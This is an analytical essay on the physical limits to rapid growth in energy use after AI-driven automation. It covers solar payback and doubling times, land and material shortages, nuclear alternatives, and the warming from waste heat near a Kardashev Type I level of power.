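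One commenter put the probability of a thousandfold rise in world energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1 per cent. He argued that energy use had grown only about tenfold in the previous century and had never doubled in less than about 20 years, and that a sizeable power station takes 5 to 10 years to build. His own figures include a doubling in 18 years, so the historical claim is slightly wrong, but a thousandfold rise in 20 years would still require energy use to double every two years.

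A participant in the same discussion accepted that nothing resembling human industrial society could do this in 20 years, but argued that a million superintelligences in command of an obedient country might design an economy that grows much faster. Barnett, who was more optimistic about AI than most of his colleagues at Epoch, gave only a 70 to 80 per cent chance that cheap AI as good as people at everything would push economic growth above 30 per cent a year. Even at 30 per cent a year, a thousandfold rise takes 26 years.

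Binder's later results fall between the two camps. With half of output reinvested and today's production methods, ten doublings would take about 20 years after full automation. If better methods cut each doubling after the second to six months, all ten would take about ten and a half years. Anyone who gives a probability below 0.1 per cent must therefore be nearly certain either that full automation is far away or that nobody will find ways to build much faster.

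Kokotajlo's date is much harder to defend. When another commenter asked why he expected the thousandfold rise to come four years after AI could do almost all remote work, he replied that replacing workers throughout the economy would take longer than developing AI able to do their jobs. But in Binder's fastest case, with factories running around the clock and no construction delays, energy output grows only about fourfold in the first four years. A thousandfold rise in that time would require machines that copy themselves many times faster than any factory working today.

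## How fast and how far solar power could expand on Earth

An energy system has to supply the energy for its own expansion. Each time humanity's power use doubles, factories must make as much generating equipment as the world already has. The energy needed to make it would limit growth even if labour were free and the factories never stopped. Solar power is the best candidate for very fast growth, but there may not be enough land for the panels needed to reach Sagan's threshold.

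### Energy payback time

Suppose a solar panel takes 365 kilowatt-hours to make and install, and delivers one kilowatt-hour a day. Its energy payback time, the time it must run to deliver the energy it took to build, is one year. A field of 1,000 panels delivers enough electricity to make about 2.7 new ones a day. If the owner puts all of it into new panels, the field doubles in a little over eight months, because the new panels help to make more. In general, the fastest possible growth rate is

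g = s/T

where T is the payback time in years and s is the share of the energy that goes into new equipment. If half the electricity goes to homes and other industries, the field takes nearly 17 months to double.

Today's panels are close to this example. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts their energy payback time at about a year, depending on location. The 2025 edition (Fraunhofer ISE) gives 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 in the sunnier south. Manufacturers cut the silicon used per watt of capacity from about 16 grams in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024 by slicing thinner wafers and making more efficient cells.

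The energy needed to make solar equipment does not currently limit the growth of solar power. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) finds that solar output has been doubling roughly every three years. If equipment takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, then at that pace making new equipment takes about a quarter as much energy as existing panels deliver. This energy requirement would limit growth only if solar power grew nearly four times as fast.

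### Why energy would hold back the other industries

Every industry has its own payback time, since steelworks contain steel and lathes help to make lathes. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates these times from US input-output tables. He includes what each industry needs indirectly through its suppliers, and assumes that robots do the work, factories run around the clock, and nobody builds equipment that only human workers would need.

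Steelmaking could replace itself in about 18 days and machine tools in 29. Oil and gas extraction would take 41 days, the longest of any sector. The whole economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year, doubling about every seven months. Binder then assumes that electricity from today's solar farms replaces all fuel. The time electricity generation takes to replace itself rises from 30 days to almost 19 months, while the times for steel and machine tools barely change. Growth falls to 0.48 a year, and the economy doubles every 17 months.

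The power sector looks able to reproduce itself quickly today partly because industry burns fuel directly for much of its heat. In an all-electric economy, the power sector would have to supply that heat too. Published energy payback times usually credit a solar panel with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which makes them shorter than they would be in a world without fuel.

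At a growth rate of 0.48 a year, going from today's 19 terawatts to Sagan's threshold would take 13 years. If energy were free, Binder's whole economy could grow at about 1.5 a year, which would cut the time to a little over four years. The industries that make machine tools and steel would prevent faster growth. Improvements in energy supply alone, such as a faster way of building solar power, could therefore save almost nine years at most.

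### A solar farm designed to last one year

Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to help it survive decades of weather. That makes sense when the power supply grows slowly. If the supply doubled every few weeks, a panel that lasted a year would have plenty of time to supply energy for making more panels, and a lighter panel would take less energy to build.

Using less material could also save more energy than improving the factories. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium works already use only about twice that minimum. Decades of engineering have hardly changed the ratio. Binder therefore assumes today's energy use per kilogram for most materials and designs every part to be as light as possible. He developed the design with Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model.

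The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would unroll it over the ground and fasten it with steel staples. It contains two layers, each half a micrometre thick, of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. In this arrangement, called a tandem cell, the upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. About half of the energy needed to make the panel goes into the plastic, and most of the rest goes into the barriers that keep out moisture. The panel alone would generate as much energy as was needed to make it in little more than a day.

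Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. Converters today would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for such rapid expansion, so Binder uses ordinary silicon, which makes the converter heavier. Aluminium lines on steel towers then carry the power to users. Without storage, a line needs about two and a half times as much conductor to carry the same average power, because it must be sized for the midday peak and carries no power at night.

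For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again. The ore takes almost no energy to obtain, so making a battery takes only about four times as much energy as it can hold. Lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage. But iron-air batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion.

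With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the whole system generates as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into the cables, converters and lines, so the time falls to 4.3 days if the users are next to the panels and rises to 28 days if they are 3,000 kilometres away. An economy growing this way would do best to put its smelters in the desert beside the solar farms. If every process used only the minimum energy its chemistry requires, the 10 days would fall to about three.

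### From payback time to doubling time

With a 10-day energy payback, the system could double in about a week if panels began generating power as soon as factories used the energy to make them. But Binder estimates an average delay of 2.4 days, even with suppliers side by side, because smelting takes time and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. This delay lengthens the doubling time to almost nine days.

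The factories take energy to build too. For example, the cell that smelts aluminium for the transmission lines would take 2.6 terajoules (2.6 × 10^12 joules) to build. The metal it makes in a year takes about 62 terajoules to produce, so after about 16 days the energy that has gone into the metal equals the energy in the cell. Spread over decades of production, the cost of the cell would be negligible. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, though, most factories are only a few weeks old and have made little to spread the cost over. Binder's equation for this is

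gT + g²S = 1

Here g is the growth rate per day and T is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. S, which measures the energy held in the factories, is the sum over 36 processes of each process's share of the payback time multiplied by its factory's break-even time. It comes to 154 days squared. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including delays in the supply chain and in building the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

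| Design | Payback time | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users beside the panels, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Users beside the panels, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Users 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Users 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

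The design without storage or transmission has one-sixth the payback time of the design in the last row, but it doubles less than twice as fast. This is because its factories stand idle at night, so the economy needs more of them.

The factory figures are the least certain part of the calculation. Binder had Claude Opus 4.8 work out the lightest plant that could run each process for a year and estimate how long robots would need to build it. Most of the estimates were two to three weeks. To check the designs, he compared the ten that matter most with their present-day equivalents. Seven were lighter, mostly by a factor of between one and six, and two were heavier. The delivery fleet was the outlier, needing one-nineteenth as much energy as today's trucking because it would run around the clock. With the equipment American industry uses now, the system would double in 32 days, not counting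 delays. Long waits between suppliers would also make little difference, since even a 12-day delay at each link in the chain leaves the doubling time at no more than about a month.

If energy supply doubled every 16 days, it would grow from 19 terawatts to Sagan's threshold in less than five months. This is a limit on how fast energy supply could grow, not a forecast of economic growth, which would also require building the machines that use the power. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are much harder to analyse from basic physics.

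### Parts that nobody has demonstrated

Perovskite manufacturing has barely begun. The Chinese company GCL Optoelectronics is running its first mass-production line and aims to deliver 50 to 70 megawatts of modules in 2026, according to its founder, Bin Fan, in TaiyangNews' *GCL Details Perovskite Commercialization & 4T Tandems*. The world installed 698 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), so GCL's target is about one ten-thousandth of that. Fan expects the modules to cost perhaps twice as much as silicon ones at first.

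Fan told pv magazine that stability was the main remaining challenge. GCL's modules can pass the industry's standard durability test when it is run for three times its normal length, but it is hard to make every module equally good in a factory that produces one every ten seconds. He told TaiyangNews that a bad module can fail very early, and that production yield will be the hardest problem for several years.

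Short lifetimes matter much less for Binder's purpose than for GCL's. The review *Green solvents, materials, and lead-free semiconductors for sustainable fabrication* puts the life of perovskite modules at one to five years, compared with more than 20 for silicon. *Comparing Environmental Impacts of Single-Junction Silicon and Silicon/Perovskite Tandem Photovoltaics* reports that perovskites lose over 3 per cent of their output a year, which is too much for one-sided tandem panels to beat plain silicon on climate impact. A panel that has to last only a year could easily tolerate a 3 per cent loss.

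The thin plastic is a more serious difficulty. GCL and most other companies with production lines put their perovskites on glass, but a sheet of glass three millimetres thick weighs 7.5 kilograms per square metre, about 75 times as much as Binder's entire panel. Plastic lets in far more water vapour than glass, and moisture destroys perovskites, so Binder relies on aluminium oxide barriers one micrometre thick to keep the moisture out for a year. GCL has a flexible module with a certified efficiency of almost 22 per cent, which shows that flexible perovskite panels can work well, but lasting a year outdoors under a film this thin would be much harder.

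Published payback times for perovskites are also far longer than Binder's. The review of green solvents reports 0.3 to 0.4 years, and *All-perovskite tandem solar cells* gives 0.35, or about four months. The difference shows how much Binder's result depends on removing material, but it does not show that he made a mistake, because the published figures are for modules built to last. A payback of 0.35 years would still allow the panels to double every three months, not counting storage, transmission and factories. The case for much faster growth than silicon allows therefore does not depend on Binder's film working exactly as he describes.

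Iron-air batteries need a catalyst that laboratories have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 in a year. If it failed early, replacing it with a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only slightly, from 55 to about 50 per cent. Scale is the larger problem. Ember estimates that the batteries installed in 2025, most of which were not iron-air, could move 14 per cent of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. A solar economy that ran through the night would have to store a much larger share.

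### How much power the surface could supply

Binder expects his panel to turn 25 per cent of sunlight into electricity under test conditions. A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. Dust, heat and wiring reduce the output by about a fifth, which leaves 40 watts of electricity per square metre.

At that yield, supplying humanity's present 19 terawatts would take 475,000 square kilometres of panels, slightly less than the area of Spain. After five doublings, panels would cover a tenth of the world's land, and after eight, about four-fifths. A ninth doubling would need more land than exists. Covering all land with panels, including Antarctica, would produce about 6 petawatts, which is 60 per cent of Sagan's threshold and gives a Kardashev index of 0.98.

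Even this figure is too high. The average patch of ground gets less light than a sunny site, about 164 watts per square metre if Millis's average is right for land, so the total would be nearly a fifth lower. Storage and transmission also waste power, so in Binder's design each watt delivered around the clock to a user 1,000 kilometres away needs about 50% more panel area than a watt at the panel. With both corrections, panels covering all the land would deliver about 3.3 petawatts, which lowers K only to 0.95.

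Commercial silicon modules convert just under 25 per cent of sunlight into electricity, according to Philipps and Warmuth, and perovskite-on-silicon cells could reach up to 35 per cent in the laboratory. *Key Advancements and Emerging Trends of Perovskite Solar Cells in 2024–2025* reports a certified record above 34 per cent for these cells. At 35 per cent efficiency, panels covering all land would produce 8.3 petawatts. Producing 10 petawatts would require modules with 42 per cent efficiency, close to the theoretical limit of about 46 per cent for a cell with two light-absorbing layers. Some laboratory cells reach 47.6 per cent, but only under light concentrated by lenses or mirrors, which work poorly under cloud because the light then comes from the whole sky.

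The oceans cover 71 per cent of the Earth, so putting panels on them would add more power than improving the cells could. With Binder's panels on all the land, covering 28 per cent of the ocean as well would reach Sagan's threshold. Companies already float panels on reservoirs, but the open ocean has storms, salt and large waves, and a plastic film stapled to the ground would not work there. Much of the ocean is also thousands of kilometres from land, which would lengthen the payback time unless the industry that used the power floated nearby.

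| Panels or light captured | Power | K |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of the land, 25% efficiency | 2 PW | 0.93 |
| All land, 25% efficiency | 6 PW | 0.98 |
| All land, 35% efficiency | 8.3 PW | 0.99 |
| All land, 46% efficiency | 11 PW | 1.00 |
| All land and ocean, 25% efficiency | 20 PW | 1.03 |
| All land and ocean, 46% efficiency | 38 PW | 1.06 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the ground | 84 PW | 1.09 |

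The rows for panels use Binder's 200 watts per square metre and leave out losses in storage and transmission. The last row uses the lower average of 164 watts.

Solar panels on the ground could not deliver the full-sunlight threshold of 174 petawatts, because clouds, air and dust reflect or absorb about half of the sunlight before it reaches the surface. Even panels that covered the whole planet and converted all the light that reached them would produce less than half of the threshold. Capturing the rest would mean collecting sunlight above the atmosphere, probably in orbit.

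The first row may be the most useful guide to what people could do in practice. About a third of the land is desert. Panels there could supply 2 petawatts, about 100 times as much power as humanity uses today, without taking any farmland or forest. That is between six and seven of the nine doublings needed to reach Sagan's threshold. For the remaining two or three, people would have to put panels where they live and grow food, or on the sea.

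### Elements that would run short

Binder compares the materials in his 1,000-kilometre design with known reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably mine today. The quantities in the table are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1 PW | Needed for 6 PW | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
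| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |
| Zinc | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 |

At 100 terawatts, about five times today's energy use, the system would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Tin and nickel would run short before 1 petawatt, and copper soon after. At 6 petawatts, demand for lead and iron would also exceed reserves. There would still be enough zinc, and enough carbon for the plastics, which need large amounts of it.

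Most of these shortages have a plausible remedy. Seawater contains enormous amounts of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to find, but it is needed only in the perovskite layers, and Binder thinks other recipes could do without it. Reserves also grow when prices rise and companies look for more ore. In *The resource demands of multi-terawatt-scale perovskite tandem photovoltaics*, Wagner, Suo and colleagues find that most materials for the working layers are abundant. The critical ones they identify are indium, gold and caesium, but Binder's panel uses no indium or gold.

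Copper would begin to limit construction earlier than Binder suggests. He writes that this would happen only once panels covered most of the land, but by his own figures the system would use up the known reserves at about 1.1 petawatts. At about 1.7 petawatts, less than a third of what the land could supply, it would use up the estimated resources of 1.5 billion tonnes, which include deposits too poor to mine profitably now. Engineers could use aluminium for much of the wiring, but the cables and converters would be bulkier, and Binder would have to recalculate how much energy they require.

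Replacing every panel each year also makes recycling essential. If recyclers lost 5 per cent of the copper annually, a 1-petawatt system would need 44 million tonnes of new copper a year to stay the same size, about twice what the world mines now. Each square metre of film would contain over a gram of lead, so leaving old panels to break up in the wind would contaminate the soil. Energy would be less of a constraint, since if panels repaid the energy used to make them in 10 days, replacing them every year would take only about 3 per cent of the system's output.

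### Nuclear power, fossil fuels and wind

Wind could not supply a Type I civilisation. Sunlight drives the Earth's winds with a total power of roughly 1 petawatt, so even turbines that captured all of it would provide only a tenth of Sagan's threshold. Hydropower is smaller still, and heat flows out of the Earth's interior at only about 47 terawatts.

Fossil fuels could supply very high power, but not for long, since all the coal people could recover would last less than a year at 10^16 watts. New gas power stations are also hard to get quickly. Casey Handmer, whose company Terraform Industries is developing fuels made with solar electricity, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *China is killing the US on energy* that buyers had already claimed the gas turbines due before about 2030. He said that expanding turbine production is expensive, whereas the United States could copy existing solar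 factories and build a complete supply chain in two years or less. Patel objected that Handmer's forecasts tend to assume a wartime effort. The companies building large data centres were still choosing gas. Handmer said this was because they could quickly connect turbines to a pipeline while turbines were available.

Known uranium resources, about 8 million tonnes, would run a 10^16-watt civilisation for four or five days, counting reactor heat as its power use. This assumes large fission reactors that each use about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year and produce about 3 gigawatts of heat. Breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into fuel, could stretch the supply to about two years. The 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium dissolved in the oceans would last breeder reactors more than a thousand years, but collecting enough each year would mean filtering about 30 times the annual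 flow of all the world's rivers.

Fusion has no such shortage, because the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to last about 50 million years at Sagan's threshold. But the easiest fusion reaction also needs tritium, which reactors would have to breed from lithium, and nobody yet runs a commercial fusion power station. Neither fission nor fusion depends on surface area, so in principle they could supply more power than solar panels on Earth ever could. The heat they release would limit them instead, just as warming from dark panels would limit solar power.

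| Source | How long fuel would last at 10^16 W | Maximum power on Earth | Time to build a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on land | needs no fuel | about 6 PW | months |
| Wind | needs no fuel | under 1 PW | months to a few years |
| Coal | less than a year | limited by fuel | years |
| Fission, ordinary reactors | days | limited by fuel | 4 to 10 years |
| Fission, breeders using seawater | over 1,000 years | limited by heat | 4 to 10 years or more |
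| Fusion using deuterium | about 50 million years | limited by heat | unknown |

Binder estimates that fossil, nuclear and solar power could all have energy payback times of days to weeks if engineers approached the physical minimum. He prefers solar power because its parts are small and start working as soon as robots lay them out. If a reactor had an energy payback time of 10 days but took four years to build, the energy used to build it would be tied up for two years on average before the reactor started running. A fleet of such reactors could double no faster than about every six or seven months. Breeder reactors might be slower, because past designs needed ten years or more to produce enough surplus fuel to start another reactor. Robots might build reactors much faster than people do, but a pressure vessel weighing hundreds of tonnes will always be harder to make quickly than a roll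 of solar film.

The quickest way to reach Sagan's threshold on Earth would therefore probably be to build solar power first and add nuclear power as the land filled up. If panels covered a third of the land, reactors would have to supply the other 8 petawatts. That would take about 2.7 million large reactors, if their total heat output is counted, compared with roughly 440 reactors operating today.

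## The limit set by waste heat

The 2.7 million reactors in that plan would release 8 petawatts of heat. Spread over the whole planet, that is about four times the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A civilisation on the Earth's surface would have to get rid of the heat from its energy use even if it had enough fuel, land and factories.

### From watts to degrees

Almost all the energy people use soon turns into heat. A moving car warms its brakes, its tyres and the air, lamplight warms the walls that absorb it, and a computer chip immediately turns nearly all its electricity into heat. The exceptions are small, such as the energy that refined aluminium stores until it corrodes and the radio waves that escape into space.

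The Earth can lose heat only by radiating infrared light, because space contains no air or water to carry heat away. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. The Earth absorbs an average of about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre over its whole surface, day and night, and has to radiate the same amount. A body without an atmosphere would radiate this much at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The Earth's surface is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared on its way out.

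If people add heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat to space. Humanity's 19 terawatts, spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, come to about 0.04 watts per square metre. Sagan's threshold comes to about 20 watts per square metre, or 8 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so to radiate 8 per cent more, the Earth's effective temperature of 255 kelvin would have to rise by only 2 per cent, or about 5 °C.

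The real warming would be much greater, because waste heat would set off the same feedbacks as carbon dioxide does. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, which by the same law would warm the Earth by 1 °C. Climate scientists expect about 3 °C, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea.

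| Heat released | Watts per square metre | Warming by the radiation law | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 TW (today) | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 200 TW | 0.4 | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 2 PW | 3.9 | 1 °C | 3 °C |
| 10 PW (Sagan) | 20 | 5 °C | 15 °C or more |
| 174 PW (full sunlight) | 341 | 64 °C | runaway greenhouse |

The last column assumes 3 °C of warming for every 3.9 watts per square metre. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (Cowern and Ahn, 2008) uses a stronger response, 3 to 4 °C for nearly 3 watts per square metre, which would mean at least 20 °C of warming at Sagan's threshold. Both are rough extrapolations, since nobody has observed the modern climate under nearly this much heating.

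Power use would reach 2 petawatts after fewer than seven doublings from today's level. At that point, waste heat alone would heat the Earth as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner calculated almost the same figure in 1975, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018). He took 1 °C as the most warming people should accept and found that 2.1 petawatts would cause it. He left out climate feedbacks, which would roughly triple the warming.

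Mullan and Haqq-Misra use limits based on how much heat mammals can survive, about 7 °C of warming for the tropics and 12 °C for most of the planet. With climate feedbacks, 10 petawatts of waste heat would cause warming beyond both limits. It would also come close to causing a runaway greenhouse, in which evaporating oceans fill the air with so much water vapour that the planet can no longer shed its heat. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that, in climate models, this process starts when sunlight increases by between 10 per cent and more than 21 per cent, which is equivalent to about 12 to 26 petawatts of waste heat.

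### Which energy adds heat

Using coal, uranium or deuterium as fuel adds heat to the Earth's surface, because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar power beamed down from orbit also adds heat, because most of the sunlight collected would have missed the planet. Wind turbines and dams add no net heat, because the energy they capture would have become heat anyway.

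How much heat a civilisation using 10 petawatts releases depends on whether that figure refers to heat or electricity. Cowern and Ahn assume that power stations turn 35 to 50 per cent of their heat into electricity. At those efficiencies, supplying 10 petawatts of electricity would release 20 to 29 petawatts of heat, well into the range where a runaway greenhouse might begin.

A solar panel adds heat only to the extent that it absorbs sunlight that would otherwise have gone back into space. Cowern and Ahn write this as

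extra heat = (a₁ − a₂) × φ × A

Here a₁ and a₂ are the albedos of the ground and the panels (the fraction of sunlight each reflects), φ is the sunlight per square metre and A is the area. The panels' electricity does not appear in the formula because it also becomes heat, only somewhere else.

In *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* (2023), Stern, Muller and colleagues measured the albedo of a desert solar field and gathered data for two others. Applying the formula to their figures gives the extra energy absorbed at the ground, in kilowatt-hours per square metre of field each year.

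| Solar field | Albedo before and after | Extra absorption | Electricity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.38 to 0.17 | 446 | 123 | 3.6 |
| Tropical | 0.18 to 0.10 | 120 | 130 | 0.9 |
| Temperate | 0.20 to 0.13 | 63 | 90 | 0.7 |

The desert field did so badly partly because its panels were only 12 per cent efficient and covered less than half the ground. Binder's plastic film would deliver about a fifth of the energy in the light falling on it. If the film reflected 5 per cent of the incoming light, the ratio over the same desert would be about 1.7. The effect on the planet would be somewhat smaller than these ratios suggest, because air and clouds absorb some of the light that bright ground reflects.

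Satellites have measured much smaller changes at existing solar farms. *A mosaic of microclimates* (2026), a review of how solar farms affect their surroundings and wildlife, reports an average fall in albedo of 0.016 across 116 sites, compared with 0.11 at a desert site in Arizona. But the 116 sites include cropland and grassland, and solar farms usually leave gaps between their rows, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of a continuous film over a desert.

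Covering a third of the land with Binder's panels would supply about 2 petawatts of electricity. If the bare ground reflected 30% of sunlight, as desert typically does, the panels would absorb about 2.5 petawatts more sunlight than the ground did. Desert solar power on that scale would therefore warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Reactors would warm it more, because generating the same electricity would release 4 to 6 petawatts of heat.

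Panels over dark surfaces add much less heat. *Physical analysis of the environmental impacts of fishery complementary photovoltaic power plant* describes simulations in which panels in American cities even raised the albedo and cooled the region. Water is also dark. Stern and colleagues give reservoirs an albedo of 0.08, and if the sea's albedo were the same, floating panels supplying 10 petawatts would add only about 1.5 petawatts of heat. But they would cover 70 per cent of the ocean and stop most of the evaporation there, which would disrupt rainfall everywhere.

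Better solar panels might avoid the problem. Ordinary panels absorb infrared light they can't convert into electricity. Cowern and Ahn modelled an idealised cell that reflected 90 per cent of this unusable light, and found that it could be brighter than the ground it covered. Such panels would cool the Earth while generating power, though Cowern and Ahn assumed that the cell makes perfect use of the rest of the light.

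### How soon steady growth would reach the limit

The best-known version of the waste-heat argument comes from the physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). He assumed that power use would grow by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century, and added the resulting heat to the radiation law. In this calculation, the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Boiling would take about 260 petawatts by his equation, and people would be in serious trouble long before power use reached that level. Murphy uses the result to show how absurd endless growth would be, and thinks energy use may well peak within decades for other reasons.

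Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use lower limits. Their model balances the heat going into the surface against the heat leaving it:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, A is the planet's albedo and Q is the waste heat per square metre. T is the surface temperature, and τ accounts for the infrared that the atmosphere sends back down. The calculation starts with humanity's power use in 1800, about 0.7 terawatts, and increases it by 1, 2 or 3 per cent a year.

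Balbi and Lingam's lower limit is 6 °C of warming, which one set of ecological models suggests could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Their upper limit is 42 °C, at which the Earth could lose its water to space. In this model, 10 petawatts of waste heat would cause almost exactly 6 °C of warming. This is slightly more than the 5 °C above because Balbi and Lingam apply the 2 per cent rise to the surface temperature of 288 kelvin.

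| Growth in power use | Years from 1800 to 6 °C | Years from 1800 to 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 960 | 1,190 |
| 2% a year | 480 | 600 |
| 3% a year | 320 | 400 |

The 2 per cent curve gives 59 terawatts for 2025, three times the actual figure. Growth of 2 per cent a year from today's level would reach 6 °C of warming in about 2340 instead of the 2280s. However, the model leaves out the feedbacks, which would make the limit arrive sooner. When Balbi and Lingam compared the model with climate simulations of waste heat in industrial regions in 2100, the model gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

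In the most favourable case considered, the civilisation runs entirely on sunlight and the extra heat is only 30 per cent of the power it uses. This assumes that its solar panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. If they converted only a fifth of it, the extra heat would be one and a half times the power used. But the 30 per cent is the albedo of the whole planet, the share of sunlight it reflects, and much of that reflection comes from clouds, which panels on the ground would leave in place.

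Balbi and Lingam also calculate that no civilisation on an Earth-like planet could exceed a Kardashev index of about 0.85 to 0.9 without making the planet uninhabitable, which would rule out Type I. This seems to be a units error. If sunlight is entered in watts per square metre, their equation gives a maximum of about 1.17 to 1.2. That maximum applies to a planet that starts at the cold outer edge of the habitable zone, and a warmer planet would have a lower limit.

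Abbot and Malani object to extrapolating past growth in power use, because so much of it came from population growth. From 1965 to 2020, income per person grew by 1.73 per cent a year and output per unit of energy by 1.2 per cent. If both trends continued but the population stopped growing, power use would grow by only 0.53 per cent a year, and a runaway greenhouse would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away.

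In their fuller economic model, the limit arrives in under 100 years, in a few centuries or never, depending largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Hein and Rudelle are less hopeful in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020). They set the limit at 7 °C of warming from greenhouse gases and waste heat combined, and find that economic growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that limit within a few centuries at best.

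Abbot and Malani make a good case that the economy could keep growing for a very long time. Their argument does not show how a civilisation could reach Type I, because an economy that avoids the heat limit by needing less energy would also stay below 10 petawatts. Centuries of slow growth are also a poor guide to a singularity. If power use doubled every year, waste heat would take seven years to match the heating effect of a doubling of carbon dioxide.

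### Heat from AI computing

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the Earth could reach boiling point in 67 years if humanity's entire energy demand grew by 15 per cent a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. But they also report that AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If AI's use alone grew by 15 per cent a year, its heat would take about 40 years longer to reach the same level, and would pass 10 petawatts after about 80 years.

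Growth of 15 per cent a year for 80 years would be extraordinary. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow it, including electricity prices and more efficient chips. They also run a simulation in which AI's demand grows by 15 per cent a year and all other demand by 2 per cent. Because the simulation leaves out climate change, its civilisation goes on extracting deuterium from the oceans until 2200, decades after waste heat would have boiled them.

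*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates a much shorter time, 6.5 years, before the Earth reaches the widely used warning level of 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The paper takes the world to be 0.3 °C short of that level. On its figures, warming the Earth by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10^23 joules, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10^23. The Earth now gains 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year more than it loses, so it would gain that much in about 6.5 years.

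AI has almost no bearing on this calculation. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of the imbalance. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), a follow-up by the same authors, puts the heat from all human energy use at one thirty-sixth of the imbalance. The electricity that data centres used in 2025 equals about one part in 12,500 of it, so switching them all off would lengthen the countdown by less than five hours.

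Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which runaway growth in computing shortens the 6.5 years to four or five. That would take an average of 200 to 430 terawatts of extra heat over the period, or 11 to 23 times all the power humanity uses today. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a goal in the Paris Agreement of 2015. The global ecosystem is not known to collapse at that level of warming, and the risks increase with warming both below and above it.

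*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), the first paper in the series, gives no figure for how much heat the Earth can take. It treats computing on solar or wind power as thermally safe. This is right for wind, but for solar it depends on the ground under the panels.

Zhu and Zhu's figure for the Earth's heat capacity is more useful for judging a fast industrial explosion. If power use doubled every year until it reached 10 petawatts, people would have released about 4.6 × 10^23 joules, which would warm the Earth by only about 1 °C. The warming might be a few degrees if the heat had no time to sink below the top layer of the ocean. If power use then stayed at 10 petawatts, the temperature would at first rise by about two-thirds of a degree a year. A civilisation might therefore reach Sagan's threshold despite its waste heat, but within a few years it would have to cool the planet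 or cut its power use.

### What it would take to stay cool at 10 petawatts

The most direct remedy is to reflect sunlight, using particles in the upper atmosphere or mirrors in space. Cancelling 20 watts per square metre would mean blocking about 8 per cent of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, five times as much as would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. A sunshade in space would need an area of at least 10 million square kilometres, about the size of Canada.

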